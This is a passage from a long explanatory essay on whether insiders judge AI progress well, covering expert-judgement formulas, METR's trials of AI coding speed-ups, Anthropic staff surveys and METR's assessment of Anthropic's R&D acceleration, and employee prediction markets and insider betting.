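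GPT-4o is also an old model, released in 2024. Wu and colleagues tested newer models but did not compare them with people. On the multiple-choice questions across all the sciences, GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% and GPT-4o 53.0%, so a current model might well match people at guessing which method will succeed. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored only 49.1%, no better than GPT-4o and below the 57% a forecaster would have scored by always answering "no". People may therefore still be better at judging whether an advance will happen at all. *ArchitectureIQ* and *TasteVal* made newer comparisons in which the leading models beat the human participants, but they tested choices between experiments rather than forecasts about the field, so they do not settle this.

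### Writing down someone else's judgement

When an expert cannot explain her judgement, other people can still study a record of the judgements she has made. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg did this with a group of clinical psychologists who had used patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each psychologist seemed to give to each score, put those weights into a formula for that psychologist, and used the formula to judge the patients again. The formulas were usually a little more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

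This is stranger than the results Kahneman and Klein cite, in which mechanical rules matched or beat human judgement. A rule fitted to outcomes can contain information the expert never had, but Goldberg's formulas contained only what he could extract from the experts' own answers.

An invented example shows how this is possible. A researcher rates eight ideas from 0 to 100. For each idea, the record includes only whether a pilot experiment worked and whether the method is simple.

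| Kind of idea | Her ratings of two such ideas | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot worked, simple method | 95 and 65 | 80 |
| Pilot worked, complicated method | 75 and 45 | 60 |
| Pilot failed, simple method | 55 and 25 | 40 |
| Pilot failed, complicated method | 35 and 5 | 20 |

The formula that best fits her ratings starts at 20, adds 40 if the pilot worked and adds 20 if the method is simple. She may not know that she gives a successful pilot twice as much weight as simplicity. Her ratings also swing 15 points either side of the formula's score, perhaps because she was tired or had just read a bad paper. As a result, she gave 45 to one idea whose pilot had worked and 55 to another whose pilot had failed, against her usual priorities. The formula applies her weights without the swings, so it ranks the first idea higher.

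If the swings have nothing to do with which ideas succeed, we can calculate what they cost her:

her correlation with outcomes = the formula's correlation × (spread of the formula's ratings ÷ spread of her ratings)

The standard deviations are 22.4 and 26.9, so her correlation with the outcomes is 0.83 times the formula's. If the formula's ratings have a correlation of 0.50, hers have one of about 0.42. Bansal and colleagues show that, in a simple statistical model, picking the top-rated of many ideas gets you, on average, a fraction of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, and that this fraction equals the correlation. Picking by the formula's ratings would therefore get 50% of that advantage, and picking by hers would get about 42%.

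Robyn Dawes found a similar effect with a committee that admitted graduate students. A 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, covering about five decades of research on such judgements, supports the general pattern, though how much a formula helps depends on the task. Dawes also found that formulas with crude weights did well as long as each cue counted in the right direction. So a formula can do well even if the expert only knew what to look at, which is easier to write down than subtle weights.

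An AI researcher may be right that she cannot explain her taste in research ideas, but a colleague with a list of her past choices might still be able to write much of it down.

*ArchitectureIQ* reports a similar experiment with language models. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 propose general rules while it answered practice questions, and scored the rules by how often they led to right answers. Giving GPT-4o up to 20 of these rules, in plain English, raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 67.6%. Opus 5 did not clearly improve, presumably because it already knew most of what the rules contained. They also fitted a short decision tree to the outcomes. It resembled the human solvers' rules of thumb and scored 61.8%, while the people averaged 51.0% on a smaller set of questions. This resembles Goldberg's effect, but the tree may simply have had better weights, because it was fitted to the outcomes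 and not to anyone's judgements.

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments copies the weights she gives to different factors, whether those weights are good or bad. If Wen and colleagues had fitted formulas to their 25 experts, the formulas would have been more consistent than the experts but probably just as useless for predicting which ideas would work.

A formula also cannot use a cue that nobody recorded. Suppose the researcher gave that idea 45 because she had seen that the pilot's success came from one lucky run, while the record says only that the pilot worked. Her low rating then reflected useful knowledge rather than mood, and the formula leaves that knowledge out. If the ideas she rated above the formula's score succeed more often than the ones she rated below it, she was using something missing from the record. Those would be the ideas to ask her about, case by case, as the researchers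 did with the neonatal nurses.

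## Developers and lab staff estimating how much AI speeds them up

Staff at AI companies who expect fast progress often cite their own work. They say a model does in an hour what used to take them an afternoon, and conclude that AI is already speeding up AI research. This claim is easier to test than most insider knowledge, because many programmers outside the companies use similar tools and experimenters can time them.

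A programmer's estimate of how much AI speeds her up also seems to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, because she uses the tools many times a day and soon sees whether the code works.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test, a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, from open-source projects they regularly contributed to. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

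Before starting each task, a developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They didn't have to use AI even when it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of having access to it. The developers finished 136 tasks with access and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

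METR measured the effect like this:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning researchers | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

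On these figures, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the 20% speed-up the developers believed in is well outside the range. The raw averages differ by 34%, but Becker and colleagues use 19% because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

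The machine-learning researchers predicted no better than the economists, though both groups had a detailed description of the study and could earn money for accuracy. Knowing how the models work did not help the researchers as a group predict how the models would affect an experienced programmer's work. Some of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and the others were academics, so their average does not show how well the company staff predicted.

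The forecasters had reasons for optimism. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Those engineers all worked on a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on code they had known for years, where an AI assistant has less to add.

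### Why it felt faster

The developers logged how long they spent on each task, so the measured times that show a slowdown were self-reported, as was the belief that AI had sped them up.

A developer who has just finished a task with AI knows roughly how long it took. To estimate how much time AI saved her, she also has to guess how long the task would have taken without it, because she did it only once.

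The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times when they worked without AI, and 0.64 when they could use it. But they misjudged how much AI affected their speed, and many hours of using it only lowered their estimate of the speedup from 24% to 20%.

Programming with AI does not really meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because the programmer gets quick feedback on whether the code works but none on how much time she saved. She can therefore become very good at using the tool and still be wrong about how much time it saves her.

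METR also labelled recordings of the developers' screens, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how they spent their time. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, reading its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%, small amounts that would be easy to forget by the end of the day.

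Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. People could easily mistake less effort for less time, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this point unclear.

Part of the explanation for the slowdown is the developers' own tacit knowledge. They reported that the AI did not use things they knew about their projects that nobody had written down. For example, a developer may know that an ugly piece of code has to stay because thousands of old programs rely on it. An assistant that has only the files will tidy it up. The slowdown was greater on the tasks that developers knew best, which fits this explanation.

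Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code and the AI's lack of unwritten context about it. They warn against relying on any one of these, because 246 tasks are too few to split into many small groups.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, among people who knew their code very well. It is not evidence that the much more capable tools of late 2026 slow anyone down. The study still shows that experienced people can be wrong about even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

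METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but the estimates suggest a speedup, whereas the first trial found a slowdown.

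METR does not trust these numbers, because more developers than before declined to take part if they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

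Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours without AI. With AI, six take 9 hours each and the other four take 2 hours each. AI reduces her total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers see 60 hours fall to 54 and report a saving of 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

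The refusals show that developers strongly prefer to work with AI, since people were giving up paid work to keep it. But that preference doesn't prove that AI saves a lot of time. Many developers in the first trial also kept using Cursor, and they were slower when they could use AI.

METR has since asked technical workers directly, and they said that AI made their work in early 2026 between 1.6 and 2.1 times as valuable, according to a METR chart reproduced by VibecodedThis in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. Value is different from speed, because someone who uses AI to build a useful chart she would never have made by hand has produced something extra without saving any time. But she still has to compare her output with what it would have been without AI, so her answer has the same weakness as an estimate of speed.

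### What Anthropic's staff say

Such answers matter more when a company uses them to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic has to judge whether its models can automate AI research, partly because models that build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them. It used to rely heavily on tests, but its models now pass most of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

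The survey was about whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic concluded that it could not easily do such a job, and argued that the risk of it automating research was therefore very low.

Sixteen people is a small sample for such a decision. Even if 17% of the staff thought the answer was yes, a random sample of sixteen would all say no about one time in twenty. The staff also had mixed incentives. Those with shares might like to think their product is brilliant, but a "yes" would have made it harder for their employer to call the risk low. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, but thought the process was breaking down and would not reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

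Asking them still has some value. A person who supervises junior researchers knows about parts of the job that no test covers, such as noticing when a result is too good to be true. She may spot what is missing from a model's work much sooner than she could write a test for it. But she is also being asked for a forecast about tools that do not exist yet, and her experience helps less with that.

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more they get done with AI. In an August 2025 survey, 132 engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive for it. Later figures come from secondhand accounts. A gentic.news summary of an Anthropic essay gives the result of a March 2026 poll, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports answers from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack.

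| When | Who answered | Their estimate of their own productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) |
| A few months before October 2026 | Staff using Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Staff using the most capable internal model | About 12 times (average) |

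Developers in METR's first trial believed that a task had taken 80 minutes when it had taken 119, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. A bias of that size could account for the entire 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025, but it could not make no gain look like twelvefold productivity. Nobody knows whether the bias has stayed the same size, and people who now supervise several agents have even less idea how they would have spent the week without them.

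### Counting code

Company records avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the number of code changes per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and code output rose sharply after adoption.

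Counting lines of code or changes can overstate productivity, because an AI can write long code where a person would have written a few lines, and an engineer can split one change into five. In METR's first trial, developers with access to AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they finished more slowly than without it.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters helps a little, but adoption wasn't random. An engineer might start using coding agents just as she begins a project that needs a lot of new code, and her output would have risen without them.

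Other measures that are harder to inflate rose much less. Deals per salesperson rose by a factor of 1.7 and hires per recruiter by a factor of 1.4. Even these may partly reflect Anthropic's success, since a product is easier to sell when demand for it is growing.

Wilmers and colleagues also found a reason why more output may not mean equally fast progress. Somebody has to check what AI agents produce, and the researchers call human attention the bottleneck. By August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything the agents produced.

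### Who leads the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the R&D Automation Index, which describes how much of its research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the aim is to let the public see what is happening inside AI companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the index rates pieces of work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Epoch AI designed the scale. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

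Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A scale with sharp steps can exaggerate a gradual change, so the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months does not necessarily mean that Claude became dozens of times more useful. Suppose that "most of a task" means at least 80% of it. If Claude could do 70% of each of a hundred tasks in February and 85% in August, the share of tasks it leads would go from 0% to 100%. That change would still be important, since a supervisor could leave for longer at a time, but it would not measure how much faster the company was moving. The share of code that AI writes has the same limitation.

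Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. The models can read only what somebody wrote down. If a researcher tells a colleague over lunch that an experiment is pointless, the colleague may then give Claude a better one to run. Because nobody recorded how the humans chose the experiment, the records may show Claude doing nearly everything from a one-line request. Outside raters could look for this kind of error by interviewing the people involved. Anthropic says it will bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like these.

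### Has the pace of development doubled?

Anthropic has also estimated how much AI has sped up the company's progress as a whole, which is what matters most for forecasts. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company gave METR a longer private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

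There is nothing tacit here. Anthropic had already put its doubts into sentences, and the public got a more confident version.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

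METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

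METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent period look fast. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered them with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

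It is possible for the polls and METR's estimate both to be roughly right. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model goes on work by staff, and the other half on waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. If AI makes the staff's half twelve times as fast and leaves the waiting alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8

Even infinitely fast staff would raise this only to 2. The split is invented, and METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would block further progress in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. The two numbers also have different baselines, because staff compared themselves with people who had no AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when staff were already using Claude.

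An employee who feels twelve times as productive may therefore be judging her own week accurately, but she would be wrong to expect the whole field to move twelve times as fast.

### Insiders were closer this time

METR's result was higher than some careful outsiders had expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had been publishing higher figures of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was 1.9 times after it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

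The insiders had better estimates than these outsiders, apparently mainly because they had private information. Anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed. Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data were enough to change the minds of METR's staff, who had not spent years at the company. They also interviewed Anthropic's researchers and may have picked up some of their opinions, but someone who had never met the researchers would interpret the index scores the same way.

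Readers still have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

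The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In September 2026, before METR's report came out, his *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, he sees diminishing returns in both research and computing power, and he found no sign that progress was accelerating.

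METR's findings count against the last of these, at least for Anthropic, but they weaken the rest of the argument less. A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace if each further improvement is harder to find than the one before. In a runaway process, each round of improvement makes the next come faster still, and we cannot tell from a year of quicker progress whether that will happen. Naam himself says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have often underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

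### Asking people or timing them

The case for staff surveys is that hardly anyone else can see the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that outsiders struggle to gauge the pace because most research happens inside the leading companies. He defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even if he is right, a company can publish the average survey answer without revealing any methods.

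Surveys are also quicker than trials. A Slack poll takes an afternoon, whereas METR published its first trial in July 2025, when the tools it had tested were already getting old, and had decided by February 2026 that its second was unreliable. Staff polled at Anthropic also got the direction right, reporting growing gains over a period in which METR later found faster progress.

These estimates are a poor guide to the size of the gain, though, which Anthropic's safety rules and most forecasts depend on. The staff's estimates in October implied a gain of 12, while METR's estimate for the company is about 2. Such estimates can also get the direction wrong, as those of METR's developers did in 2025.

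METR suggests several ways to get better measurements, including short, intensive trials with higher pay, tasks that the researchers set, and more detailed surveys of time use. All the trials still require somebody to work without AI, and fewer people will agree to this every year.

An AI company with a new internal model could avoid the problem by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of its engineers a few weeks early, while the rest kept using the old one. It could then compare how long each group took over tasks chosen in advance. Nobody would have to give up AI, so the trial would not measure how productive the engineers would be without it, but it would test the latest claim from the Slack polls, in which staff reported about six times their normal productivity with Mythos 5 and twelve times with its successor. If those estimates are right, the engineers who got the new model first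 should finish comparable tasks in about half the time.

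## Employees' forecasts and bets inside large firms

An employee who gives a wrong forecast in a Slack poll loses nothing. Some large firms have instead asked their staff to bet in *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts that pay 1 unit of currency if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely will buy below 0.70 and sell above it, so the price settles near the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

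*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes basic materials. The version published in a journal in 2015 disguises Koch as "Firm X". Cowgill helped set up Google's market when he worked there, so he was not a neutral observer.

### Staff against the company's own forecasters

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
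|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | A hand-picked group |
| Number of traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Number of questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes a quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Market's squared error, compared with the company's own forecast | 27% lower | About 25% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

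At Google, most of the serious questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a product would launch on time. About a third of the markets were for fun, to attract participants. Ford's staff bet on the weekly sales of six vehicle models and on whether focus groups would like proposed features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Koch's staff bet on economic statistics, commodity prices and politics.

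The comparison at Ford is the most interesting because the company employed an expert to forecast sales and used the forecasts to plan production. The market's squared error was about 25% lower than the expert's, so if the expert typically missed by 1,000 vehicles, the market missed by about 860. With only 78 forecasts to compare, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The expert also knew something the traders did not. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the best prediction of sales combined the two forecasts, with a weight of 0.67 on the market's and 0.38 on the expert's.

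Google's rival forecasts were less formal than Ford's. The organisers asked a product manager to divide the possible results into ranges she thought equally likely, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz worked out her forecast from those ranges. She may not have tried as hard as Ford's expert.

These comparisons suggest that a crowd of employees can forecast better than the colleague responsible for the forecast. They don't show whether employees can beat well-informed outsiders, because everyone who took part worked for the company.

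### Who was too optimistic

Employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, looked at questions with two possible answers, one of them better for Google. On average, the price of the better answer implied a 46% chance, but that answer was right only about 20% of the time, weighting questions by trading volume. Bad luck probably doesn't explain this, since Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

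The traders were too optimistic mainly about whether projects would finish on time. They showed no clear bias about demand for Google's products, and they were slightly too pessimistic about news from outside the company.

New employees were more optimistic than people who had been there longer. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that most of the new employees came straight from university, and suggest that they mistook targets for predictions. Google officially advised setting goals that teams would meet 65% of the time, but new employees may have taken deadlines at face value because they hadn't yet seen many launches slip.

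This is the clearest sign in the study that people learn about a firm's future by working there. Most of what they learn, that projects tend to run late, can be stated in a sentence. Newcomers who are told this still have to learn how late projects run and which teams to believe, which is probably harder to pass on.

The traders' mood also affected prices. When Google's shares rose by 2% in a day, the prices of outcomes that were good for Google rose by 3 or 4 percentage points relative to an average day. People who bought at these higher prices did worse than usual, which would not have happened if good news about the projects had caused both rises. The effect was gone two days later.

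The people closest to a project predicted it less well than some of their colleagues did. Team members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They tended to bet on good outcomes and made no reliable profit. Long-serving software engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. The team members may have been overconfident, or they may have wanted prices that made their project look good to managers, who would see them on the home page of the company's internal website.

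The best forecasters at Google seem to have been people who understood the work but had little stake in the project they were forecasting. An AI researcher who predicts what her own team's next model will do has a stake in the result, so it would be more useful to ask an experienced colleague from another team.

The optimism in Google's market had faded by the end of the period. Traders improved with practice, and those who kept losing tended to stop trading. They got results every quarter, the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein say people need to develop skill. Ford's market on car features ended after about two weeks, so its traders never had the chance to learn that features with mixed support among employees would do badly in focus groups.

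Koch's traders, however, showed almost no bias even at the start, so practice in the market cannot be the whole explanation. They bet on things like unemployment and the price of spandex in China, and it may be easier to be realistic about those than about whether you and your friends will finish on time.

### Neighbours who traded alike

Cowgill and colleagues also had the latitude and longitude of Google employees' desks. People who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make the same bets. An employee who traded in an outcome was 12% to 20% more likely to buy if a colleague ten feet away had bet on it. The similarity shrank with distance across a floor, and people on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. A five-foot partition between two desks made no difference.

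People also traded alike, though less closely, if they went to each other for professional advice, had the same senior manager or shared a native language other than English. Friendship had little effect once the researchers took these other links into account.

Google gave its American staff new desks about every 90 days, which let the researchers test whether sitting together made employees bet alike or like-minded people chose to sit together. An employee's bets resembled those of her current neighbours and of the people she had sat near three months earlier, but not those of the people she would sit near three months later. Sitting together therefore probably caused the similarity.

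The neighbours may have been passing on knowledge. For example, an engineer might overhear that testing has gone badly and sell the contract on an on-time launch. Google's managers believed in this sort of exchange. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and its chief economist, Hal Varian, had published a list of rules for managing knowledge workers that included "Pack Them In".

The neighbours may only have been passing on opinions. If one confident person in a group of six desks thinks a launch will go well, the other five may buy too, and the price will move as if all six had looked into it. Goldman's argument about agreement applies here, since the other five add no evidence unless they had some chance of noticing that the first person was wrong.

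The desk data show whether neighbours agreed, not whether they were right, so they cannot separate these readings. A better test would be whether people made more money on the bets they shared with their neighbours than on their other bets. Both readings are probably true. The market was fairly accurate overall, so some real information reached it, but the swings with the share price show that Google's employees could also be wrong together.

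Even if everything the employees passed on was knowledge, little of it was tacit in the strong sense of being impossible to put into words. Somebody had said "the testing is going badly" aloud without anybody putting it in a document. Cowgill and colleagues note that the questions were mostly side issues for the people betting on them. People may have other ways of passing on what matters to their own jobs. So the finding is weak evidence about how researchers share the craft of training a model, though it is one more reason not to count colleagues at an AI laboratory as independent witnesses when they agree.

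### Why the markets closed

The economist Robin Hanson, who built one of the earliest corporate markets, has questioned these favorable results. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports his remark that whether the markets worked depends on what one means by "worked", since the companies discontinued them.

Google's internal prediction market, Prophit, closed for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. According to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, the team behind it wanted to turn it into a public product, which American gambling law prevented. Google lobbied for an exemption, but after the 2008 financial crisis politicians were reluctant to allow new kinds of trading. The team gradually broke up, and the last contracts settled in 2011.

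At other companies the markets seem to have been too informative. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four where senior managers had a market shut down or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. They say most readers would have heard of one of those projects, which became a debacle, but they cannot name it. A manager in charge of a failing project has an obvious reason to keep its odds private. There are also more respectable reasons to limit a market. Staff may work harder if they are a little too hopeful, and the company may have to tell its shareholders if a market price predicts the failure of an important product. Google avoided the disclosure problem by running no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

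Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior manager, and traders in its prediction market gave it little chance of doing so in the next. One executive took the forecast well, telling a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". He then changed the plans for the job, and Google filled it that quarter. He probably already knew that the search was going badly, but the forecast made it awkward to keep pretending otherwise.

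### Google's second market and ChatGPT

Schwarz started a second market at Google, called Gleangen, in April 2020. Its early questions were about the pandemic, such as when offices would reopen, and several times employees' bets gave a company policy high odds well before Google adopted it. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet. Schwarz found the same optimism about Google that Cowgill had found.

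He had more trouble getting managers to use it. He offered forecasts to the teams that decide how many computers to buy for Google's data centres, where a mistake can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that the market would be more accurate. But hundreds of people used the existing forecasts, and the managers' performance depended more on whether those people could follow and adjust them than on accuracy. Earlier, at Google's sister company Waymo, a vice-president had told him that his forecasts would help divisions share information, and that the vice-president's own division was trying to prevent this.

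In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model teams ran a forecasting contest about language models. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its success alarmed Google's top executives. Schwarz says employees who worked on language models, or who had used Google's unreleased chatbot, were much less surprised.

The contest's questions were about Google's own plans, such as whether Gmail would include a language model by spring 2023, and not about what OpenAI or Microsoft would do. With questions about those companies, it could have been excellent evidence of what AI insiders know. As it is, there is no price from before ChatGPT's release to show what the insiders expected. There is only Schwarz's recollection that they were less surprised, and people easily come to believe afterwards that they saw something coming. If he is right, the insiders had an advantage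 because they had used a chatbot the public had not seen, an experience outsiders could not have until ChatGPT came out.

Gleangen was still running in August 2024. That summer, an Anthropic employee announced that Anthropic had also started an internal market. If Anthropic published the market's past prices after the questions resolved, outsiders could score its employees' forecasts instead of relying on polls.

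### Betting on AI launches in public

Employees can now bet real money outside the company, on Polymarket and Kalshi, where the events include AI companies' announcements. Polymarket's trades appear on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so anyone can see what an account bet but not who owns it.

In February 2026 OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation into the use of confidential information on prediction markets. The company evidently concluded that the employee had broken its rules. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, says OpenAI disclosed neither the person's name nor the trades, so outsiders cannot tell what the bets were about or whether they won.

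Other trades are documented in more detail, but it is less certain who made them. Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, counted 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events at OpenAI, including the launches of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the most striking case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser.

This is suspicious, but it isn't proof. If 2,000 people with no inside information open new accounts to bet on an AI launch, and one in ten happens to be right, anyone who later searches the ledger will find 200 new accounts with suspiciously good timing. The 13 accounts are harder to explain by luck because they seem to have acted together. But one person could own all of them, and that person might be a business partner of OpenAI or a journalist with a tip.

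Prosecutors have made a much more specific accusation against a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, though it doesn't concern an AI launch. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Its press release, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, says he used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets were about Google's annual list of most-searched people. According to an Associated Press report published in The Western Journal as *Google Employee Charged with Stealing Search Data*, he first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would come top, then placed new bets when Google's internal figures showed the singer D4vd ahead.

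The claims that a Google engineer engaged in insider trading on Polymarket are allegations. His lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes WIRED.

Companies have been slow to respond. In March, Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses about their rules and found that few mentioned prediction markets explicitly (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception, since it had explicitly banned such bets shortly before it dismissed the employee. Google had no comment at the time, but after prosecutors charged Spagnuolo, it put him on leave and called the bets a serious breach of its policies. Polymarket has rewritten its rules to forbid trading on confidential information.

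### Weeks, not decades

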